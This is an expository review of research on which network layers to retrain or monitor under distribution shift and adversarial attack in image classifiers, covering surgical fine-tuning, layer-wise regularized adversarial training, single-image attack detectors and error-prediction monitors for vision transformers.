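In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of retraining under several distribution shifts, which are differences between the images a network learned from and those it classifies later. They fine-tuned one block of a pretrained ResNet on a small labelled sample of the new images and froze the rest of the network. For CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, the sample was 1,000 images at the highest severity. The table gives accuracy on new images, in percent.

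| Dataset | What changes | Best part to retrain | No retraining | Best part only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Image corruption | First block | 52.6 | 82.8 | 79.9 |
| ImageNet-C | Image corruption | First block | 18.2 | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Living-17 | Kinds of animal within each class | Middle block | 80.7 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Entity-30 | Kinds of object within each class | Middle block | 58.6 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
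| CIFAR-Flip | Labels in reverse order | Last layer | 0 | 93.8 | 85.9 |
| Waterbirds | Link between bird type and background | Last layer | 31.7 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
| CelebA | Link between hair colour and gender | Last layer | 27.8 | 86.2 | 82.2 |

Retraining only the early layers worked best for corruptions, the middle layers for changes in features, and the last layer for changes in how features relate to labels. But choosing which layers to retrain accounted for only a small part of the improvement. On CIFAR-10-C, retraining every layer added 27.3 points, and retraining only the best block added another 2.9. On Living-17, the advantage was only 0.4 points, which is less than the standard error of 0.7 for full retraining. The advantage on CIFAR-10-C also shrank as the labelled sample grew, which suggests that freezing the other layers helps mainly by preventing the network from overfitting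 a small sample.

Lee and colleagues prove a simple version of the rule for a network with two layers. Its output is v · φ(Bx), where B and v are the weights of the first and last layers and φ is a nonlinearity. Suppose a corruption multiplies every image by an invertible matrix A, so the network receives Ax. Changing the first layer's weights from B to BA⁻¹ undoes this exactly:

BA⁻¹(Ax) = Bx

The last layer then receives the same input as before. Retraining only the last layer may not be enough, because the old first layer may discard information that the label depends on. If the images stay the same but every target output is multiplied by t, replacing v with tv is enough. A fixed matrix can sometimes reverse a brightness change or Gaussian blur, but it can't reverse pixelation, which turns different images into the same one, or random noise, which differs from image to image.

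In another experiment, they damaged one part of a CIFAR-10 network by adding noise to its weights. They then retrained each part in turn, with these accuracies:

| Part retrained | Damage in first block | Damage in second block | Damage in third block | Damage in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Second block | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Third block | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
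| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| All layers | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Retraining the damaged part usually worked far better than retraining any other single part. The exception was damage to the last layer, which retraining the third block could repair just as well by changing the features passed on to that layer. As in the adversarial block-retraining experiments, a successful repair doesn't prove the fault was in the retrained layers. Retraining the whole network came within a point of the best result, except when the damage was in the first block.

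Trying every block requires a separate training run for each. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues took each group of weights, divided the length of its loss gradient by the length of the weights, and gave groups with a higher ratio a higher learning rate. This took a single run and matched or beat ordinary full retraining on all seven datasets. On CIFAR-10-C it reached 81.4%, about halfway between full retraining and the best single block. The method needs labelled images but no depth profile.

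### Transformers and adaptation without labels

The evidence for the rule is weaker in vision transformers. Lee and colleagues first found large advantages with CLIP, a model pretrained on images with text. On Living-17, retraining only the third of CLIP's four groups of blocks gave 86.1%, while retraining the whole network gave 77.3%. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals with different lighting, retraining only the embedding layer gave 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for the whole network.

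The Camelyon17 advantage nearly disappeared with AdamW, an optimizer that often suits transformers better. Retraining only the embedding layer reached 96.9% and full retraining 96.4%, compared with 96.2% without any retraining. On satellite images from a new region, retraining the last three blocks of a larger transformer reached 52.4%, and retraining the whole network reached 52.9%. Part of the earlier advantage therefore probably came from a poor method of full retraining.

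Engineers often have no labels for new images, but they can still use test-time adaptation, which *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* defines as modifying a pretrained model using unlabelled test images. Lee and colleagues tried this on ImageNet-C with a small transformer, adjusting its weights so that its average prediction over altered copies of each image became more confident. Without adaptation, accuracy was 46.5%. When they kept the adjustments from one image to the next, adapting all layers reduced accuracy to 1.8%, but adapting only the first block raised it to 49.0%. When they reset the weights after every image, adapting all layers was slightly better than adapting only the first block, at 47.8% compared with 46.7%. Restricting the changes to early layers therefore helped by stopping errors from accumulating, and gave no advantage when the weights were reset.

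More recent experiments have produced conflicting results about where to adapt a transformer. *ZOTTA* (2026), a gradient-free adaptation method, updated three neighbouring layers of a ViT-Base at a time. Updating layers 3 to 5 worked better than updating everything, updating layers 6 to 8 made performance worse, and changing layer 0 caused a noticeable drop. This contradicts a rule of always starting with the first layer. However, gradient-free methods have particular trouble adjusting many weights at once, which could explain why full updates did poorly.

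*Mint* (2025) compared several places to adapt a CLIP-style ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy was 63.6% after updating the layer that turns patches into vectors, 63.4% after updating the last block, and 71.0% after updating the layer normalization weights throughout the network. Layer normalization weights only rescale and shift activations, so updating them made a small change at many depths. The comparison varies both the depth and the type of weight, but it shows that a local repair can be much worse than one spread through the network.

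*GeneralizeFormer* (2025) fits the original rule better. It generates new layer weights for each set of test images. It mainly changed the low layers for shifts in the input, the middle layers for shifts in the features, and the high layers for shifts in the output. However, changes to other layers might have worked as well.

*FORGE* (2026), a method for small vision models on microcontrollers, chooses which layers to recalibrate by ranking them on one set of synthetic corruptions before deployment, then tests the choice on another set. On CIFAR-10-C, recalibrating the top three layers gave 93% of the benefit of recalibrating all 21. Recalibrating the top eight recovered 19.6 points, slightly more than the 18.4 points from all 21. That small advantage may be optimistic, because eight was the number of layers that performed best on the test corruptions. The ranking transferred well, with five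 of the six most important layers the same in both sets of corruptions.

Another possible repair is to leave the network unchanged and read the answer from an earlier layer. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) trained linear probes on each block of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. As the new images differed more from the pretraining images, performance declined at the final layers but declined less at the intermediate layers. In a similar test, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that after fine-tuning, probe accuracy instead rose up to the last layers. An intermediate probe is therefore most promising when there are enough labels to train a small classifier but retraining the network isn't practical.

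### Penalizing the least stable layer

Unlike these repairs, Layer Sustainability Analysis begins with an ordinary depth profile. The method, from *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework* (Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani, 2022), computes the relative change between clean and attacked activations at every layer that has weights. It then calculates the mean and standard deviation of these changes over all layers and images, and lists the layers whose change exceeds the mean by more than a chosen number of standard deviations.

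They then train the network on attacked images with an extra penalty:

training loss = loss on attacked images + Σ γ_l × relative change at layer l

The sum covers only the listed layers, and γ_l sets the penalty's strength at each. The ranking doesn't show whether a layer also changes a lot under harmless transformations, as a benign reference would. Khalooei and colleagues found that the profiles for random noise and attacks had similar shapes, so some of the listed layers may amplify any change.

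They tested whether the top-ranked layer was the best one to penalize, but only in a toy network that separates two interlocking half-circles of points. Layer 2 ranked first. The next table shows their accuracies averaged over unattacked points and five attack strengths, with one row for each method of adversarial training.

| Training method | No penalty | Penalty on layer 0 | Penalty on layer 1 | Penalty on layer 2 |
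|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.0 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 83.1 |
| PGD | 76.7 | 77.5 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| FAST | 79.9 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 82.3 |
| TRADE | 79.6 | 77.0 | 77.3 | 84.3 |

Penalizing layer 2 gave the best result every time, and penalizing the other layers usually did harm. But layer 2 was both the least stable layer and the last one before the output, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the benefit came from its instability or its position.

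The gains on photographs were small. With the penalty, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 64.4% to 66.1% in VGG-19 and from 52.3% to 53.8% in a wide ResNet. Khalooei and colleagues report these as improvements of 8.52% and 7.55%, but those figures are the changes in accuracy added up over five attack strengths. Accuracy without an attack fell slightly in both networks. A network for handwritten digits gained more, from 83.0% to 90.3% on average, mostly at attack strengths beyond those used in training.

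It is also unclear whether the penalized layer was the least stable one in VGG-19. Khalooei and colleagues applied the penalty to layer 1, but they name layer 0 as the least stable in one place and layer 1 in another. Their account of the digit network has a similar discrepancy. They evaluated all of these models with the single-step fast gradient sign method, a weak test. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, an undefended ResNet-110 kept 25.75% accuracy under that attack but 0% under multi-step PGD.

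The penalty could also improve the score without making the network more robust. Training could lower the relative change by adding a large constant to a layer's activations. The next layer can then subtract that constant, leaving the disturbance at its original size. Anyone using this penalty should therefore check that the raw change shrinks too.

A more useful test would be to rank the layers of an image classifier by instability, repair each layer separately with the same training budget, and check whether the most unstable layers are also the ones where repair helps most. The test should include layers from the middle and bottom of the instability ranking. If only the most unstable layers are repaired, a success doesn't show that the ranking helped to choose them, because repairing other layers might have worked just as well.

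### Detecting an attack from one image

A depth profile compares a clean image with its changed copy, but a deployed network receives only one image. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun and colleagues use that single image and check whether its representations are consistent across the network's layers. Their detector combines two scores, and they fit both using only benign images.

The first score is called Recovery Testing. For each earlier layer, Yun and colleagues train a small network to reconstruct that layer's representation from the last one before the label scores. If an attack alters an intermediate representation in a way that the last one doesn't reflect, the reconstruction error should rise. With e_k as the squared error at layer k, and m reconstructed layers, the score is

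(log m − entropy of softmax(e)) × log(average e)

The first factor is zero when all errors are equal and grows when one dominates. Suppose three layers have errors of 1, 1 and 5. The first factor is 0.92, the logarithm of the average error is 0.85, and the score, their product, is about 0.78. If the same total error were spread equally over the three layers, the score would be zero.

The detector is based on the idea that attacks cause large changes at only a few layers, as Yun and colleagues' paired-input profiles suggested. However, the concentration factor contributes little to detection. On CIFAR-10, removing it lowered the average detection score by 1.04 points, compared with 10.02 for removing the size of the errors. The reconstruction errors are evidently useful even without information about which layer they came from.

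The second score, Logit-layer Testing, measures how much the output changes for a given change in the features. Yun and colleagues train up to six image transformations that alter intermediate features but leave the predictions for benign images stable. They apply these to the incoming image, divide the change in its output probabilities by the change in its features, and give more weight to images with uncertain predictions. A high score means a modest change in features produced a large change in the output, as one would expect close to a decision boundary.

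The detector combines the two scores by converting each to its position among benign scores, mapping that position to a value on a normal distribution, and adding the squares of the two values. Because of the squaring, it also flags images whose scores are unusually low.

Yun and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an attacked image gets a higher score than a benign one, which is 50% for random guessing. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the combined detector reached 99.85% against the fast gradient sign method and 95.95% against Square Attack, which uses the network's output scores but not its gradients. For a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, it reached 97.60% against the fast gradient sign method, 99.99% against PGD and 91.19% against Carlini–Wagner. Each score alone did better against Carlini–Wagner, so combining them doesn't always help.

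The detector also worked on a ViT-B/16, though less consistently. On CIFAR-100, its AUC was 88.18% for the fast gradient sign method, 84.54% for PGD and 99.99% for Carlini–Wagner. An older detector reached 91.05% for the fast gradient sign method. The tests on the transformer and the convolutional networks used different attack strengths, so the gap between them may not come from the architecture alone.

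A detector with a high AUC can still miss attacks at a practical threshold. At a 5% false alarm rate, the ResNet-110 detector caught 99.27% of PGD images but only 84.84% of fast gradient sign images. It caught 88.86% of AutoAttack images, and only 93.87% even when half of all benign images raised an alarm. The 99.99% AUC for AutoAttack can't come from the same test, because these detection rates allow an AUC of at most about 97%. Rejecting the flagged images reduced the system's accuracy on benign images from 92.49% to about 88.7%.

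### Attackers who know the detector

These results assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. Yun and colleagues also tested an attack that tries to both change the label and lower the detection score. They counted the system as successful if it kept the correct label or flagged the image. At a 5% false alarm rate, the system succeeded on 20.72–23.39% of images, depending on how the attacker balanced the two goals. Against ordinary PGD of the same strength, it had succeeded on 99.27%.

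The attacker faces a trade-off between making an error worse and reducing the Recovery Testing score. On images where PGD had already caused an error, the directions that achieved these two goals were nearly always opposed, with a median cosine of −0.762. This makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it.

Combining the detector with an adversarially trained classifier raised the success rate to 93.32–93.57%. In a separate test, a classifier that resisted 55.88% of attacks on its own resisted 83.08% with the detector. The detector is therefore more useful for supplementing a robust network than for replacing one. These figures come from a limited set of attacks, and Yun and colleagues note that stronger attacks aimed at the detector still need to be tested.

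### False alarms in new conditions

A threshold that works on one kind of harmless image can fail on another. In the paired-input analysis, a threshold based on noise alone flagged most harmless crops. That analysis used the clean copy of each image, though, so it doesn't describe the deployed detector.

Yun and colleagues set the deployed detector's threshold to give 5% false alarms on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and applied the same threshold to changed images. They then set a new threshold for each type of change.

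| Change to the images | False alarms with original threshold | False alarms after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

Recalibration requires only benign images from the new conditions, with no labels and no changes to the network. But the experiment measured only false alarms. A threshold that accepts most pixelated images must be higher than the original, so it will probably miss more attacks.

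Raising the threshold also assumes that all incoming images share the new conditions. If one image in ten is pixelated and the rest are ordinary, the original threshold flags about 12% of benign images overall. Applying the higher threshold to every image would make the detector less sensitive on the ordinary ones. An engineer could use separate thresholds if the system can recognize pixelation reliably, but an attacker might then pixelate images to get the higher threshold.

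Even a 5% false alarm rate may be too high where attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, a detector with that rate produces about 50 false alarms for every attack it catches. Some of those alarms may still be useful, because the network could mislabel a heavily pixelated image even if nobody tampered with it. Many users mainly want to know whether the label is wrong, which calls for a different monitor.

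### Predicting errors from the last layers

Beigelman and Freiman (2026), in *LogitDynamics*, predict whether a vision transformer's label is wrong. They freeze the weights of a ViT-Large and attach a linear readout to the class token at each layer. They save the scores of the model's final predicted class and its strongest competitors from the last few layers and the final classifier.

Seven additional measures describe how the leading classes change between those layers. These include how often the top class switches, how many different classes appear among the leaders, and how early the top class settles on the final one (prediction depth, restricted to the last few layers). A linear classifier then uses all of these values to estimate whether the answer is wrong. This takes a single forward pass and doesn't require a clean copy of the image.

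Beigelman and Freiman measure performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged images that are real errors, averaged over different detection rates. Random flagging would score the same as the network's error rate, and a perfect monitor would score 1.

| Dataset | Error rate | Largest final score | Trained on top final scores | LogitDynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
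| ImageNet | 0.203 | 0.540 | 0.610 | 0.646 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.069 | 0.368 | 0.416 | 0.443 |
| Places365 | 0.445 | 0.697 | 0.728 | 0.723 |

LogitDynamics improves on the network's largest final score by 0.106 on ImageNet, 0.075 on CIFAR-100 and 0.026 on Places365. But it has an advantage over that score because it is trained on examples of correct and incorrect predictions. The middle method in the table is trained on the same kind of examples but uses only the top final scores. Compared with that method, using several layers adds 0.036 on ImageNet and 0.027 on CIFAR-100 but loses 0.005 on Places365.

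The CIFAR-100 result is also less certain than the ImageNet one. Beigelman and Freiman held out 15% of each dataset for testing, so the CIFAR-100 test set has 1,500 images, with about 100 errors. A difference of 0.027 could change noticeably with another random split.

These gains came from the class scores at the intermediate layers, not from the measures of class changes. Adding those measures lowered the monitor's score by an average of 0.011 when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. But when Beigelman and Freiman trained the monitor on one dataset and tested it on another, the measures raised its score by an average of 0.016. This may be because class scores vary in size between datasets, while a late switch from one class to another is a sign of uncertainty in all of them.

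This makes class changes more promising for a monitor that has to work in new conditions, although the three datasets contain only ordinary, uncorrupted images. An engineer expecting fog or sensor noise would need to test the monitor on those corruptions and compare it with one trained only on the top final scores.
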